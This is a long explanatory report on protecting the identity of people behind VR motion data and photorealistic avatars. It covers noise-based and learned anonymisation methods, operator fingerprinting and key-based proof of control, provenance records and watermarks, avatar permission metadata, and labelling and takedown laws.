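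| Live stream | Software on the headset alters movements before they reach an app or other users | Whoever controls the headset or its operating system |
| Stored data | A leaderboard alters recordings before it publishes them | Whoever controls the headset, and anyone who received the live session |

Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on defences: 27 on protecting the live stream, 20 on protecting stored data, and only three on acting before sensing. Only the last approach works against the headset's maker, but it puts the burden on the user. A dance teacher, for example, can hardly disguise her walk for an hour and still teach. Software for stored data can use the whole recording and has no tight time limit. Live software has to alter each frame within milliseconds, without access to later frames, while an attacker can study the finished session for as long as they like.

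With on-device processing, the headset or phone alters the data before sending it. Where on the device this happens determines whom the user is protected from. *Going Incognito in the Metaverse* (Nair, Munilla-Garrido and Song, 2022) describes MetaGuard, an "incognito mode" that users add to a virtual-reality application as a plug-in. It hides their true measurements from the game's server and other players, but not from the application itself. Running the same code in the headset's firmware, its built-in software, would also protect users from applications, but manufacturers control the firmware and the researchers had no access to it. Neither version protects users from the manufacturer.

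For an avatar made from a phone video, on-device processing would mean running the body model on the phone and uploading only altered poses. If the phone uploads the video first, altering the poses afterwards can hide the teacher's identity from her students but not from the platform.

### Adding noise to body measurements

MetaGuard changes measurements that reveal a person's body, such as height, wingspan and the ratio between arm lengths. It relies on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a released value can reveal about the true one. In the local version, the user's own device adds the noise, so the user doesn't have to trust a server. A randomised method M satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for any two possible true values x₁ and x₂ and any set S of outputs:

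Pr[M(x₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x₂) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the privacy protection. At zero, the output reveals nothing about the true value. At ε = 1, no output can be more than about 2.72 times as likely for one person as for another. An attacker who starts with even odds between two candidates can therefore be at most 73% sure which of them it is.

Suppose a platform assumes that every user is between 1.5 and 2.0 metres tall. Two users' heights can then differ by at most 0.5 metres, which is the sensitivity, Δ. The usual method adds noise drawn from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. With ε = 1, the distribution's scale, Δ/ε, is 0.5 metres, which is also the average size of the error. If the dance teacher is 1.70 metres tall, about 61% of draws would put her outside the assumed range, some at absurd heights. MetaGuard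 uses a bounded version that redraws until the value falls inside the range, without breaking the privacy guarantee. *Exploring the Uncoordinated Privacy Protections of Eye Tracking and VR Motion Data* (2024) describes an experiment with nearly the same settings, ε = 1 and a range of 1.32 to 1.82 metres.

Suppose the draw makes the teacher 1.85 metres tall. MetaGuard multiplies her headset's height by 1.85/1.70, so that she appears 1.85 metres tall when standing while the floor stays where it is. If it always added 15 centimetres, her head would appear to float above the floor when she lay down, revealing the offset. MetaGuard scales her reach in a similar way, so that her virtual hands touch when her real ones do. To hide which hand she prefers, it sometimes mirrors the avatar and her view of the world, which also makes text appear backwards.

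MetaGuard keeps the same noise throughout a session and draws fresh noise for the next, so that a false height can't link the two. This works only if nothing else links them. If the teacher logs in under the same account name each week, an attacker can combine her false heights. The ε values add up, so after ten sessions the total is 10, and the limit on the ratio has risen from 2.72 to about 22,000. With plain Laplace noise, the standard deviation of the average of her false heights falls from 71 centimetres after one session to 7 after a hundred. She could avoid this by keeping one false height permanently, but others could then use it to recognise her from place to place.

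The guarantee also covers only the measurements that receive noise. MetaGuard leaves the rotation of the head and hands unchanged, and the study of 55,541 players suggests that movement reveals more about identity than body size does.

### Transferring movement to another skeleton

Motion retargeting discards the person's proportions and shows the movement on a different body. *Adversary-Guided Motion Retargeting for Skeleton Anonymization* (Carr, Xu and Lu, 2024) uses a dummy skeleton as that body. One network encodes the recorded movement, another encodes the dummy's proportions, and a decoder combines the two into a new sequence of poses.

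If the dummy has shorter arms than the teacher, nobody can measure her arms from the result, but the description of the movement could still reflect her style of moving. During training, the network therefore learns to produce descriptions that a second program can't use to identify the person. Researchers call this adversarial training, and the methods in the next two subsections also use forms of it.

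### Deep motion masking

*Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization* (2023) describes a method that tries to separate a person's actions from their identity. It uses two networks trained on pairs of 30-second Beat Saber recordings. The action network classified whether recordings of two different players came from the same level, with 99.4% accuracy. The user network classified whether recordings from two different levels came from the same player, with 92.8% accuracy.

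Another network, the anonymiser, takes a recording and 32 random numbers and returns altered movement. It was trained to leave the action network's description of the recording unchanged while making the user network's description depend on the random numbers. These numbers determine which stranger the player looks like, and the headset would draw new ones once per session. A last network removes some of the jitter. The whole process adds less than a millisecond of delay.

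The developers tested masking and MetaGuard on 1,000 players against two kinds of attacker. An unaware attacker trains a program on unprotected recordings, then uses it on protected ones. An adaptive attacker knows the privacy method and trains the program on recordings protected by it. The table shows how often three programs, two based on decision trees and one newer neural network, identified the right player.

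| Attacking program | No protection | MetaGuard, unaware | MetaGuard, adaptive | Masking, unaware | Masking, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 90.3% | 57.4% | 79.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| LightGBM | 91.0% | 67.0% | 84.3% | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| Neural network | 96.5% | 81.3% | 96.3% | 3.7% | 0.1% |

MetaGuard gave some protection against attackers who didn't know it was in use, but almost none against the adaptive neural network, which learned to ignore the altered measurements and use the others. Differential privacy still protected the measurements it was applied to, such as height, but MetaGuard left others, such as wrist movements, unaltered.

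In the adaptive test of masking, the neural network did worse after training on masked data than before, and its 0.1% accuracy is what guessing among 1,000 people would give. It had seen each player masked with only one set of random numbers, so it probably learned a false identity that had disappeared by the next session. An attacker with the masking software and some unmasked recordings of the teacher could mask them hundreds of times with different numbers and learn what stays the same. The developers did not test against such an attacker, so the figures below 4% may be too optimistic.

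Such gaps in testing are common. Of the defence papers in the review by Ibragimov and colleagues, 26 tested only against unaware attackers, 11 only against adaptive ones, and five against both. An unaware attacker fails partly because protected data looks unfamiliar, a problem that more training can solve. An adaptive attacker may also switch to data that the method doesn't change. If a platform disguises head and hand movement but sends eye movement unchanged, the attacker can use the eye-movement data.

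### MIRAGE

*MIRAGE* (Carr, Che and colleagues, 2026) uses the adaptive attacker's score as its main measure of privacy. This attacker has labelled, unprotected recordings of everyone on the list and a copy of the anonymiser, so it can produce as much protected training data as the recordings allow.

MIRAGE protects full skeletons of 25 joints that a platform might send to another company for analysis. For each new frame, a transformer (a network that weighs earlier parts of a sequence when it processes the current one) calculates a correction:

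released pose = original pose + β × correction

β is normally 1, and lowering it weakens the protection. Because the network also uses earlier frames, the correction can respond to how the person moves as well as to a single pose. Training favours corrections that prevent programs from identifying the person but still let programs recognise the action, and it penalises stretched bones and sudden jumps. The finished system shifts joints by about 21 centimetres on average, least along the spine and most in the legs.

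The main test used laboratory recordings of 40 people, so a random guess would be right 2.5% of the time. The training and test recordings came from different camera angles. The table shows results for one recognition program, trained to identify either the person or one of 49 actions. "Existing" means the program was trained only on original skeletons, and "retrained" means it was trained on protected ones.

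| Protection | Names the person, existing | Names the person, retrained | Names the action, existing | Names the action, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | n/a | 89.1% | n/a |
| Earlier frame-by-frame method (Moon and colleagues) | 44.3% | 69.4% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| Strongest retargeting method | 22.1% | 12.2% | 75.8% | 55.4% |
| MIRAGE | 10.4% | 43.4% | 37.0% | 83.9% |

MIRAGE reduced the retrained program's identification accuracy from 75.4% to 43.4%, while the accuracy of retrained action-recognition models fell only from 89.1% to 83.9%. The strongest adaptive attacker, which used a different program and longer training, identified people correctly 49.3% of the time, about 20 times the rate of guessing. Carr and colleagues would have reported about 10% if they had tested only existing identification programs.

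The accuracy of existing action models drops to 37.0% on skeletons altered by MIRAGE. Retrained models can recover most of the information about actions, but the altered skeletons no longer resemble the data that the existing models learned from. A physiotherapy company with a ready-made analysis program would have to retrain it before using the data. Reducing β to 0.3 brings the accuracy of existing models back up to 77.7%, but it also lets a retrained identifier name the right person 59.6% of the time.

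The retargeting method hides identity better than MIRAGE, but even retrained models mislabel nearly half the actions. The method also needs a target skeleton and a complete recording, so it can't protect a live class. Its retrained attacker did worse than the existing one, which suggests that developers should run both tests and report the higher figure.

Moon and colleagues' method preserves actions almost perfectly but barely hinders a retrained attacker. MIRAGE's advantage over it may not come only from using earlier frames, because MIRAGE also moves the joints more than twice as far.

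Protection varies widely between people, which the averages don't show. Existing identification programs recognised the median person in at most 2.2% of clips, but one of them recognised its most exposed person in 43.9%. For seven of the twelve programs, the same two people were the most exposed. Someone with an unusual build or way of moving may therefore get much less protection than average, and has no easy way to find out.

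Carr and colleagues also trained MIRAGE on two other datasets. In the one with 106 people, identification by a retrained program fell from 67.6% to 36.5%, and action recognition fell from 88.2% to 74.8%. In the one with 100 people, identification fell from 45.6% to 17.8%, and action recognition fell from 90.8% to 84.9%.

On a server's graphics processor, MIRAGE takes about 8 milliseconds per frame for a short clip, fast enough for live video. In the version with the best results, delay and memory use grow with session length. A version that uses only the last 16 frames at each step avoids this, but a retrained identifier is then right 46.9% of the time.

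MIRAGE has no mathematical guarantee, and Carr and colleagues write that it "does not anonymize". They advise against presenting it to the people it protects as anonymisation in a legal sense. That advice seems right for a European platform, since it would be hard to call skeletons anonymous when they identify the right person nearly half the time.

Keeping actions recognisable to software is also a low standard for an avatar. Software can still recognise the dance teacher's kick when her avatar's foot is 20 centimetres from where she put her own, but her students would learn the wrong step.

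### Changing the face while keeping broad traits

Disguising a lifelike avatar's movement does little to hide its owner's identity if it still has the owner's face. *Towards Privacy-preserving Photorealistic Self-avatars in Mixed Reality* (Wilson, Bindschaedler and colleagues, 2025) proposes two methods that give the avatar a different realistic face while trying to preserve the user's apparent age, gender and race. The paper cites research suggesting that people want their avatars to match them in these traits, and argues that an exact likeness is unnecessary.

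Both methods depend on generators that store a face's identity as a list of numbers, separate from its expression, head position and lighting. They treat the list as an arrow pointing from the centre of a many-dimensional sphere to its surface. The angle between the arrows of two similar faces is small.

**AvatarLDP** draws a new arrow at random around the original one. A large ε keeps the new arrow close to the original, while a small ε spreads the draws almost evenly over the sphere. It satisfies a form of differential privacy whose limit depends on how different two faces are. If the tips of their arrows are a distance d apart, the probabilities of drawing any given new arrow from each differ by a factor of at most e^(εd). The tips of opposite arrows are two units apart, so ε = 1 allows a factor of up to about 7.4.

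**AvatarRotation** turns the arrow by a fixed angle in a random direction. It has no comparable guarantee, but the user can choose how much the new face differs from their own. AvatarLDP sometimes produces a face close to the original, which a user might reasonably take for a failure.

In either case, the user's device changes the arrow before sending anything, and the generator draws the new face with the user's current expression. The table shows results for 3D avatars of 256 people. A random guess at the person's identity would be right about 0.4% of the time. The other columns show how often software assigned the avatar the same gender, race or emotion as the original.

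| Avatar | Matched to its owner | Same gender | Same race | Same emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.1% | 89.1% | 78.9% | 64.1% |
| AvatarLDP, ε = 10 | 20.3% | 70.3% | 58.2% | 50.4% |
| AvatarLDP, ε = 1 | 3.9% | 65.2% | 51.2% | 46.1% |
| AvatarRotation, 90° | 2.0% | 58.6% | 37.9% | 45.3% |
| AvatarRotation, 150° | 0.8% | 41.4% | 34.8% | 39.1% |

The methods hide the face well from ordinary recognition software, but they preserve broad traits less well than the idea behind them suggests. After a 90-degree rotation, the avatar keeps its owner's apparent gender only slightly more than half the time. Traits survived better in flat images. With SimSwap, one of two face-image generators that Wilson and colleagues tested, a 150-degree rotation cut matches among 1,000 people from 84.5% to 1.3% and kept the same gender in 87.7% of cases. But SimSwap also leaked identity. Even when SimSwap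 received a completely random arrow, software matched 14.5% of the results to the original person.

The label "differentially private" means little without the value of ε and a test on the particular generator. At ε = 50, software matched 87.5% of the 3D avatars to their owners but only 23.6% of the SimSwap images.

The 3D generator was trained on only 256 people, and it produced unintelligible faces when given newly chosen identity numbers. Wilson and colleagues solved this by blending the stored identity data of the one to eight real people nearest to the new identity vector. The disguised avatar may therefore resemble someone else who never agreed to have their face used to disguise strangers. The tests did not measure this resemblance, because they counted only matches with the avatar's owner.

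Wilson and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the method, but tested the method with ordinary face recognition. This mismatch may matter most for large rotations. With GHOST, the other face-image generator, a 150-degree rotation produced an equal error rate of 85.8%. A rate above 50% means that the software tended to rate strangers' photographs as more similar to the altered face than the owner's real photographs. An attacker who noticed this could reverse the software's answers and be wrong only about 14% of the time.

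Unrelated faces tend to lie about 90 degrees apart, so a photograph at 150 degrees would probably stand out in a search. Wilson and colleagues warn against a rotation of 180 degrees because an attacker could undo it by applying the same rotation again, but some of this weakness seems to appear before the rotation reaches 180 degrees. A 90-degree rotation may be safer against an adaptive attacker, even though its results in the table are slightly worse.

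### What users notice and accept

A privacy method only helps if people keep it switched on. Yet of the 30 defences Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed that act before sensing or on the live stream, only ten came with a user study. MetaGuard's main developers chose how much noise to add to body measurements by trying different amounts themselves in three applications.

The study of deep motion masking had 182 participants, most of them expert Beat Saber players. They watched sets of four recordings and tried to pick the altered one. When the recording being tested was left unaltered as a control, they picked it 18% of the time. They picked masked recordings only slightly more often, and recordings altered by MetaGuard nearly three times as often as masked ones. Software, however, could tell masked from real movement with almost 100% accuracy.

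In a simulation of 1,000 masked plays, scores changed by 0.7% on average, but the distance between a cut and the centre of the block changed by about 6.5 centimetres. *Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization* advises against using the method for telemedicine or the remote operation of equipment, where such errors could matter.

Developers often measure how useful altered movement is by its distance from the original. *Why User Studies and Participant Experience Reporting Matter for VR Motion Privacy?* (Ibragimov and Ragan, 2026) tested whether this distance predicts what people accept. The study showed 286 people Beat Saber recordings altered with random noise, smoothing or a lower frame rate, at average distances of 1 to 11 centimetres from the original. Distance explained 0.8% of the variation in each participant's acceptance, while ratings of trust,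 privacy risk, and accuracy in space and time explained 37.5%.

Trust had the strongest link with acceptance, but participants rated both for the same recording in the same sitting, so some of the link may reflect a general liking for that recording. Viewers also can't see whether a method works, so they could accept one that looks smooth and trustworthy but doesn't protect anyone.

The participants were mostly young computer science students, and people with more experience of virtual reality were less satisfied in several comparisons. Both studies used recordings, so they give little evidence about nausea, fatigue or clumsiness while wearing a headset. Ibragimov and Ragan cite one experiment in which 18 people used altered movement directly. As the methods got stronger, random noise harmed usability more than smoothing did.

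### Being recognisable to some people and not others

The dance teacher wants her students to recognise her avatar and learn from how it moves. Any student who can see the avatar can also record the screen, and recognition software can then identify her from the same features. A better algorithm won't remove this conflict, because an avatar that reveals nothing about its owner to any viewer can't look like her to her students.

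A person can show different avatars to different audiences. Wilson and colleagues propose faithful avatars for secure settings, such as a call with family or verified colleagues, and altered ones for public settings. Their example of a public setting is an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting in virtual reality, where a malicious member could look up the others by their faces. Even a secure setting is only safe if everyone in it can be trusted, since a colleague can also take a screenshot.

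Someone who disguises her avatar in public has to decide how long to keep each disguise. If she keeps one altered face, regular acquaintances can learn to recognize her by it, but anyone who connects it to her name can follow her from then on and tell others. Changing faces at every login makes her harder to follow, but friends have to learn a new face each time. She could tell a few people privately which avatar is hers, though they would also need a way to check who is controlling it.

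Dance is an especially hard case for motion masking. In Beat Saber, the level defines the action, and the player's personal way of moving is incidental, so software can replace it. But a dance teacher's way of moving is part of what she teaches, so a masked avatar of her might perform the right steps without the style her students are paying to learn.

Even a successfully disguised avatar reveals a good deal about the person. AvatarLDP tries to preserve apparent age, gender and race, which may be enough to expose someone to discrimination. Altering the face also doesn't hide the voice, walk or eye movements.

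## Checking, labelling and removing avatars in virtual worlds

A stranger copies the dance teacher's photograph from her studio's website, generates a lifelike avatar from it, and uses the avatar to sell private lessons in a virtual world. Her students recognise her face, and if the stranger also has her voice, they have almost no way to tell by sight or sound that someone else is controlling the avatar, as Pedrouzo-Rodriguez, Delgado-DeRobles and colleagues warn in *Is It Really You?* (2025).

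Whether an avatar can be trusted depends on four separate questions. Companies and lawmakers have proposed several safeguards, and most help with only one or two of these questions, although the proposals often suggest that a single safeguard would make avatars trustworthy in general.

| Question | The stranger's avatar | The teacher's own avatar | What could help answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is depicted? | The teacher | The teacher | Face comparison |
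| Did she agree? | No | Yes, to certain uses | A signed consent record |
| Who is operating it now? | The stranger | The teacher or a substitute | Movement habits or a secret key |
| Did AI make it? | Yes | Yes | A label, watermark or provenance record |

Both avatars depict the same person and are made with AI, so face recognition and AI labels can't tell them apart even if they work perfectly. Deepfake detectors can't either, because they look for traces that a generator leaves in a video. *Micro-Expression-Aware Avatar Fingerprinting via Inter-Frame Feature Differencing* (Chapariniya, Odobez and colleagues, 2026) points out that these traces are the same whoever drives the avatar. A consent video like HeyGen's records agreement when the company makes the avatar, but doesn't show who operates it later.

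### Recognising the operator by facial movement

Avatar fingerprinting tries to identify an avatar's operator from the avatar's movements. Prashnani, Nagano and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA introduced the task in *Avatar Fingerprinting for Authorized Use of Synthetic Talking-Head Videos*. Their software marks 126 points on the avatar's face in each frame and measures the 7,875 distances between pairs of points. A neural network turns these distances from 71 frames, just over two seconds of ordinary video, into a template.

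During training, the network learns to give similar templates to clips driven by the same person, whichever face they show, and different templates to clips of the same face driven by different people. It also learns to treat a clip with shuffled frames as if a stranger had driven it, so it has to use how a smile develops as well as how it looks. To check an avatar, the software compares a new clip with earlier ones driven by the authorised person.

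Prashnani and colleagues generated over 650,000 videos of 161 people and kept 35 of those people for testing. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the software rates a clip driven by the authorised person as a closer match than one driven by an impostor. Guessing scores 0.5, and the software averaged 0.85, or 0.83 with generators it hadn't trained on. It did worse with people who show little emotion and when the generator failed to reproduce an expression, such as one participant's squint that came out as closed eyes.

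Chapariniya and colleagues use a simpler way to remove the face's appearance. They treat the description of frame t as a sum, fₜ = a + μₜ, where a is the look of the face, which hardly changes, and μₜ is the movement. Subtracting each frame's description from the next cancels a:

fₜ₊₁ − fₜ = μₜ₊₁ − μₜ

This method reached an AUC of 0.877 on the same collection of videos. But Chapariniya and colleagues cite another team's finding that fingerprinting programs can learn shortcuts, such as recognising which dataset a video came from.

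Pedrouzo-Rodriguez, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Avatar Fingerprinting*, tested how well such programs cope with new conditions, using three newer generators and recordings of 109 actors from two datasets. The average AUC of three programs was 95.2% with the generator LivePortrait and the larger dataset. For the same programs, it fell to 78.4% on videos from another generator, GAGAvatar, and to 67.5% on LivePortrait videos of actors from the smaller dataset. The smaller dataset is harder in any case, since programs trained on it reached only 79.4%. Training on all three generators helped, with an AUC of 89.6% on LivePortrait videos. An impostor can choose which generator to use, so a platform should pay more attention to the lower figures.

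Even an AUC of 95.2% leaves room for many errors, because AUC isn't the share of correct decisions. If the scores for authorised users and impostors followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.95 would mean an equal error rate of about 12%, and 0.85 would mean about 23%. At the 12% rate, a platform that checked 1,000 authorised users would wrongly challenge about 120 of them. Fingerprinting currently seems accurate enough to prompt a second check but not to lock someone out.

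The movement habits that expose a user to re-identification can therefore also help her prove that she is in control of her avatar. This kind of proof is hard to combine with privacy, because the platform needs to keep a template of how she moves, which would probably be biometric data in the EU. If she anonymises her movement, she removes the evidence the check relies on. A substitute teacher using the avatar with her full permission would fail the check unless the platform also had the substitute's template.

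These three studies used avatars that copy a human driver's facial movements. HeyGen's generator needs no driver and imitates the depicted person's own habits, so a stranger who types a script for such an avatar might pass a fingerprint check.

### Proving control with a secret key

*MoSign*, a design from September 2026, lets a user prove who they are to one chosen party while staying anonymous to everyone else. Suppose the teacher joins a support group with a disguised avatar and wants only the moderator to know that she is the same member as last week. They share a secret key, k, in advance. The check then works as follows:

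1. The moderator's software sends a random number, r, that it uses for only one session. A shared clock divides time into periods of about ten seconds, numbered e.
2. The teacher's headset computes HMACₖ(e ‖ r ‖ ctx), a code that nobody can calculate without the key. The last part, ctx, names the application and the moderator. The headset keeps 30 bits of the code and expands them to 63 so that the moderator's software can tolerate some errors.
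3. The headset repeats the 63 bits about four times to fill 256 positions, then scrambles them with a second stream of bits made from the same key.
4. A motion generator describes the teacher's movement by its content, which is what her body does, and by 256 style numbers, which it would normally draw at random from a bell curve centred on zero. MoSign keeps the random sizes of these numbers but uses the scrambled bits, bᵢ, to choose their signs: zᵢ = |ζᵢ|(2bᵢ − 1).
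5. The moderator's software estimates the signs from the avatar's movement, unscrambles them, and counts how many of the 63 bits match. About half would match by luck. Luck would produce 47 or more matches in roughly 6 of every 100,000 attempts.

Observers without the key can't tell that a player is sending a MoSign signal, because the scrambled bits look random and a bell curve is symmetrical. The best detector in the tests scored an AUC of 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. The signal also didn't undo anonymisation. Software identified 3.4% of 1,000 Beat Saber players after deep motion masking, and 2.4% after the signal was added.

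With clean motion data, MoSign accepted 99% of genuine users, typically after two seconds of movement. The rate fell to 78% when the software received only a short cropped segment. Checking is harder for a moderator who sees only the avatar on a screen, because ordinary pose software erases the signal. A special reader that uses the key recovered 81% of the bits from rendered video, or about 51 of 63. With a raised camera and parts of the body hidden, it recovered 76%, or about 48 bits, barely above the 47 matches needed.

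An impostor can't replay a recording, because the code expires within 20 seconds and each session needs a new code. But if the moderator's software reuses a random number, replays within those 20 seconds always work. An impostor who tries variations succeeds about 0.02% of the time with one attempt and 1.7% with 64, so the moderator has to limit attempts. MoSign isn't designed to stop a live relay, in which the impostor passes the challenge to the real key holder and forwards the response.

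The biggest practical problem is delay. The headset must collect 9.8 seconds of movement before it can send any, which rules out a live dance class. A shorter version cuts the delay to two seconds, which is still awkward in conversation. The output is also rougher than the original, with planted feet sliding in 14.2% of frames, compared with 6.6% before processing, though most of this comes from the motion generator, not the signal. Nobody has yet tested whether users notice or mind.

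MoSign proves only that the operator's device has the key. A former colleague with a copy of the key would pass the check, and so would the stranger with the stolen face if the stranger had set up a key with the moderator first. The moderator has the same key and could forge the signal, so the teacher can't use it to convince a court or another platform that she was there.

### Provenance records and watermarks

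A provenance record is metadata about where a file came from and how people have changed it. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose supporters include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. The standard builds on existing technology, including X.509 certificates, which websites use to prove their identity (C2PA, 2025).

A C2PA record contains statements, such as which tool made an image and when, and a digital signature from whoever vouches for them. A "hard binding" ties the record to the file through a hash, a short number calculated from the file's contents. If anyone changes the contents, the hash no longer matches. A "soft binding" uses a watermark or a fingerprint of the content to find the record after such a change. If a file format cannot hold a record, C2PA's implementation guidance allows the record to be kept in a separate online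 store.

A valid signature shows who signed the record and that the file hasn't changed since. It doesn't prove that the record is accurate, and even an accurate record may not show whether the person depicted consented. The stranger's avatar, for example, could carry an accurate record of which generator made it from a photograph and when. A missing record proves little, because most files have never had one and anyone can remove one.

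The live video chapter of the C2PA specification (January 2026) gives methods for verifying a stream segment by segment. These methods could suit a platform that sends users finished video of an avatar. They fit less well where users' devices draw the avatar from a stream of poses, because the platform then has no finished video to sign.

A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content itself, so it can survive the loss of metadata, but editing can damage it. *RAW* (Parry, Saunders and Namboodiri, 2026) tested existing watermarking methods on 50 avatar videos from five commercial providers and found that removing the background, a routine step for avatar videos, made the watermarks much harder to recover. The paper's own method reconstructs the face in 3D and puts the watermark in its texture, the flat image that wraps around the surface. This method scored 95.6% for robustness to background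 removal and 92.4% for robustness to zooming.

Those tests used finished videos. A 3D avatar that users can animate poses another problem, because its surface bends when it moves. *面向三维高斯泼溅版权保护的可变形数字水印* reports that existing watermarking methods for models made of 3D Gaussians struggle with complex changes of shape, and presents a watermark called DeformDefender to address this. *NGS-Marker* deals with the theft of parts. Many watermarks can be read only from rendered images, which leaves the underlying Gaussians unprotected, so a thief could take an avatar's head and put it on another body.

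Even a watermark that survives all this identifies only the file it came from. The stranger made the new avatar from a photograph on a website, so it has no watermark from any avatar the teacher made.

### Permission fields and the missing consent field

VRM, a file format for humanoid avatars, is an extension of glTF, a common format for 3D models. It is popular among VTubers and users of social virtual worlds. VRM 1.0 has fields in which a creator states what others may do with the avatar:

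| Field | Choices |
|---|---|
| Who may perform as the avatar | Only the author, people with a separate licence, or everyone |
| Commercial use | Personal non-profit, personal for profit, or corporate |
| Violent, sexual, political or religious, and antisocial or hateful uses | Allowed or not, with a separate setting for each |
| Changing the file | Prohibited, allowed, or allowed with redistribution of the result |
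| Passing the file on, and crediting the creator | Separate settings |

These fields are more specific than many platforms' terms, and software can read them. But they are only the author's statements, and a program can ignore them. They also depend on the author having the right to grant these permissions. The stranger could name himself as the author, allow everyone to perform as the teacher, and still produce a valid VRM file.

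Passoja, the actor whose face Activision reused in Call of Duty, made this point more broadly in a July 2026 presentation to the Metaverse Standards Forum, an industry group. According to his presentation, existing metadata designs provide a general manifest for avatars, a way to record changes of owner, and metadata for NFT avatars, but none has a field for the consent of the person depicted. He argues that when an avatar moves between worlds, its geometry moves with it but the consent does not.

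Passoja proposes a shared format for a consent reference, a live lookup that lets any platform check whether consent still stands, and an up-to-date map of relevant laws. He holds two patents on digital identity and rights management and lists a role as chair of a task force on machine-readable consent, so he has a stake in the solution he proposes.

He seems right about the gap, although it has more to do with agreement between platforms than with technology. His slides show a sample C2PA record with entries for a performer's name, an identity check and the company that hired the performer. Developers could add a consent entry in the same way, but other platforms would have to recognise it and act on it.

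The live lookup matters because a "yes" stored in a file stays there after the person withdraws consent. But if every world queries the same server when the teacher's avatar arrives, whoever runs the server learns where the avatar goes. Worlds could reduce this tracking by downloading a list of withdrawn consents instead, though withdrawals would then take effect after a delay.

A consent field would also need a signature from the depicted person, or from someone who had checked their identity. Otherwise, a stranger could fill it in. It is harder to decide whether a virtual world should accept a realistic avatar that has no consent record. Refusing all such avatars would exclude most existing files, but accepting them would let strangers use a person's likeness without consent.

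### One avatar, two worlds

Suppose the teacher makes her own avatar in one virtual world. She agrees that her studio may use it for Tuesday classes until June, but not for advertising. The platform stores this agreement with her account, along with a template of her facial movement. The avatar file has a C2PA record and VRM fields that allow only people with a separate licence to perform as her.

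In May the studio exports the file to a second world. The Metaverse Standards Forum (2026) describes a typical route, in which an avatar passes through authoring tools and a processing pipeline, then reaches platforms as a glTF file with metadata. The teacher's shape, face, clothes and skeleton arrive intact. Her other protections may not:

- **The consent terms** stay in the first world's database. The VRM fields have no place for "Tuesday classes until June".
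- **The check on who is operating** doesn't work, because the second world has no template of her movement and shares no key with her.
- **The provenance record** no longer matches if the second world compresses the textures or simplifies the mesh, unless its software signs a new record of the change.
- **The permission fields** may disappear if the second world converts the file to its own format.
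- **Her later withdrawal** reaches only the first world, unless somebody passes it on.

In July the avatar of her still works in the second world, and the world's operator has no reason to think anything is wrong. The operator's records may even correctly list the studio as the file's owner.

Passoja rightly warns that neural processing between creation and distribution erases cryptographic bindings, since someone who rebuilds an avatar from a screenshot makes a new file with a new hash. But the claim that this processing also erases "all watermarks" is too strong, because some survive rendering and editing in the tests above.

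### Whether labelling laws reach a live avatar

Several governments now require labels on AI-generated content. Passoja notes that none of the laws he surveyed mentions 3D avatars, so whether each law covers them depends on how broadly it describes content.

| Law | Starts | Main duty | Does it reach a live 3D avatar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 942 | August 2, 2026 | Large AI generators embed a hidden label in images, video and audio, and offer a free detection tool | Yes for generated video, doubtful for a 3D file or a game engine's picture of it |
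| California AB 853 | January 1, 2027 for platforms, 2028 for cameras | Large platforms detect and keep provenance data, and recording devices offer to add it | Only if the world is a covered type of platform and the avatar has readable data |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2, 2026 | Generators mark their output, and professional users disclose deepfakes | Probably for a realistic avatar in a video call, less clearly in a game |
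| China's labelling measures | September 2025 | Visible labels, and hidden labels in metadata | Probably, because the measures include virtual scenes |
| India's IT Rules | February 2026 | Labels on realistic synthetic content, and fast removal | Probably if it looks like a real person, but not if it is a cartoon |

SB 942 applies to AI generators with more than a million monthly users. The hidden label it requires contains the provider's name, the system and version, the time, and a unique identifier, but not the name of the depicted person or the operator. The penalty is $5,000 per violation per day.

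SB 942 exempts services that offer "exclusively non-user-generated" games and other entertainment. A single character creator or uploaded skin ends the exemption, as Passoja warns, but losing it doesn't make a game an AI provider. A virtual world that lets users upload avatars and runs no generator of its own still falls outside the law's main duties, contrary to Passoja's claim that it would face them in full.

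AB 853 fills part of that gap by covering distributors with over two million users. Passoja counts avatar platforms among them, but the statute refers to social media, file-sharing services, mass-messaging services and search engines. A social world could well qualify as social media, though that is harder to argue for an ordinary multiplayer game.

Another California bill, SB 1000, would remove the million-user threshold and limit the games exemption to games that aren't photorealistic. It was still pending in July 2026, according to Passoja, and would take effect immediately on becoming law. The two-year legislative session ended on November 30, so if the bill hadn't passed by then, its sponsor would have to introduce a new bill.

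Article 50 applies to companies of any size, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In late 2025, the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time to add machine-readable marks, so the August deadline may not apply to older products.

The EU's definition of a deepfake covers images, audio or video that resemble a real person and would falsely appear authentic. A lifelike avatar of the teacher in a video call fits this definition well. In a virtual world where everyone knows that the figures are avatars, a platform could argue that nobody mistakes them for real footage, although students might still be wrong about who controls the teacher's avatar. The disclosure duty also excludes people acting for personal, non-professional reasons, so the stranger selling lessons would have to disclose that the avatar is artificial,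 but a prankster with the same file might not.

Article 50 also applies when a program runs the avatar and talks to users. The program's provider must make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This helps a student find out whether a person is controlling the avatar, but not who that person is.

China's measures deal with virtual worlds most directly, requiring a conspicuous notice on the opening screen of a virtual scene. A single notice may meet that requirement but give users very little information about any particular avatar inside.

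### Removing an avatar, and removing the wrong one

The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 covers sexual images published without the depicted person's consent, including realistic computer-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content, which can include games, must remove such material within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The requester must sign the request, identify the material, state a good-faith belief that it was published without consent, and give contact details.

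A platform could disable the file for a sexual avatar of the teacher and delete saved recordings. But a live performance may end long before the 48 hours are up, and the same avatar in a new pose isn't an identical copy. The Act doesn't cover the stranger's dance lessons because they aren't sexual.

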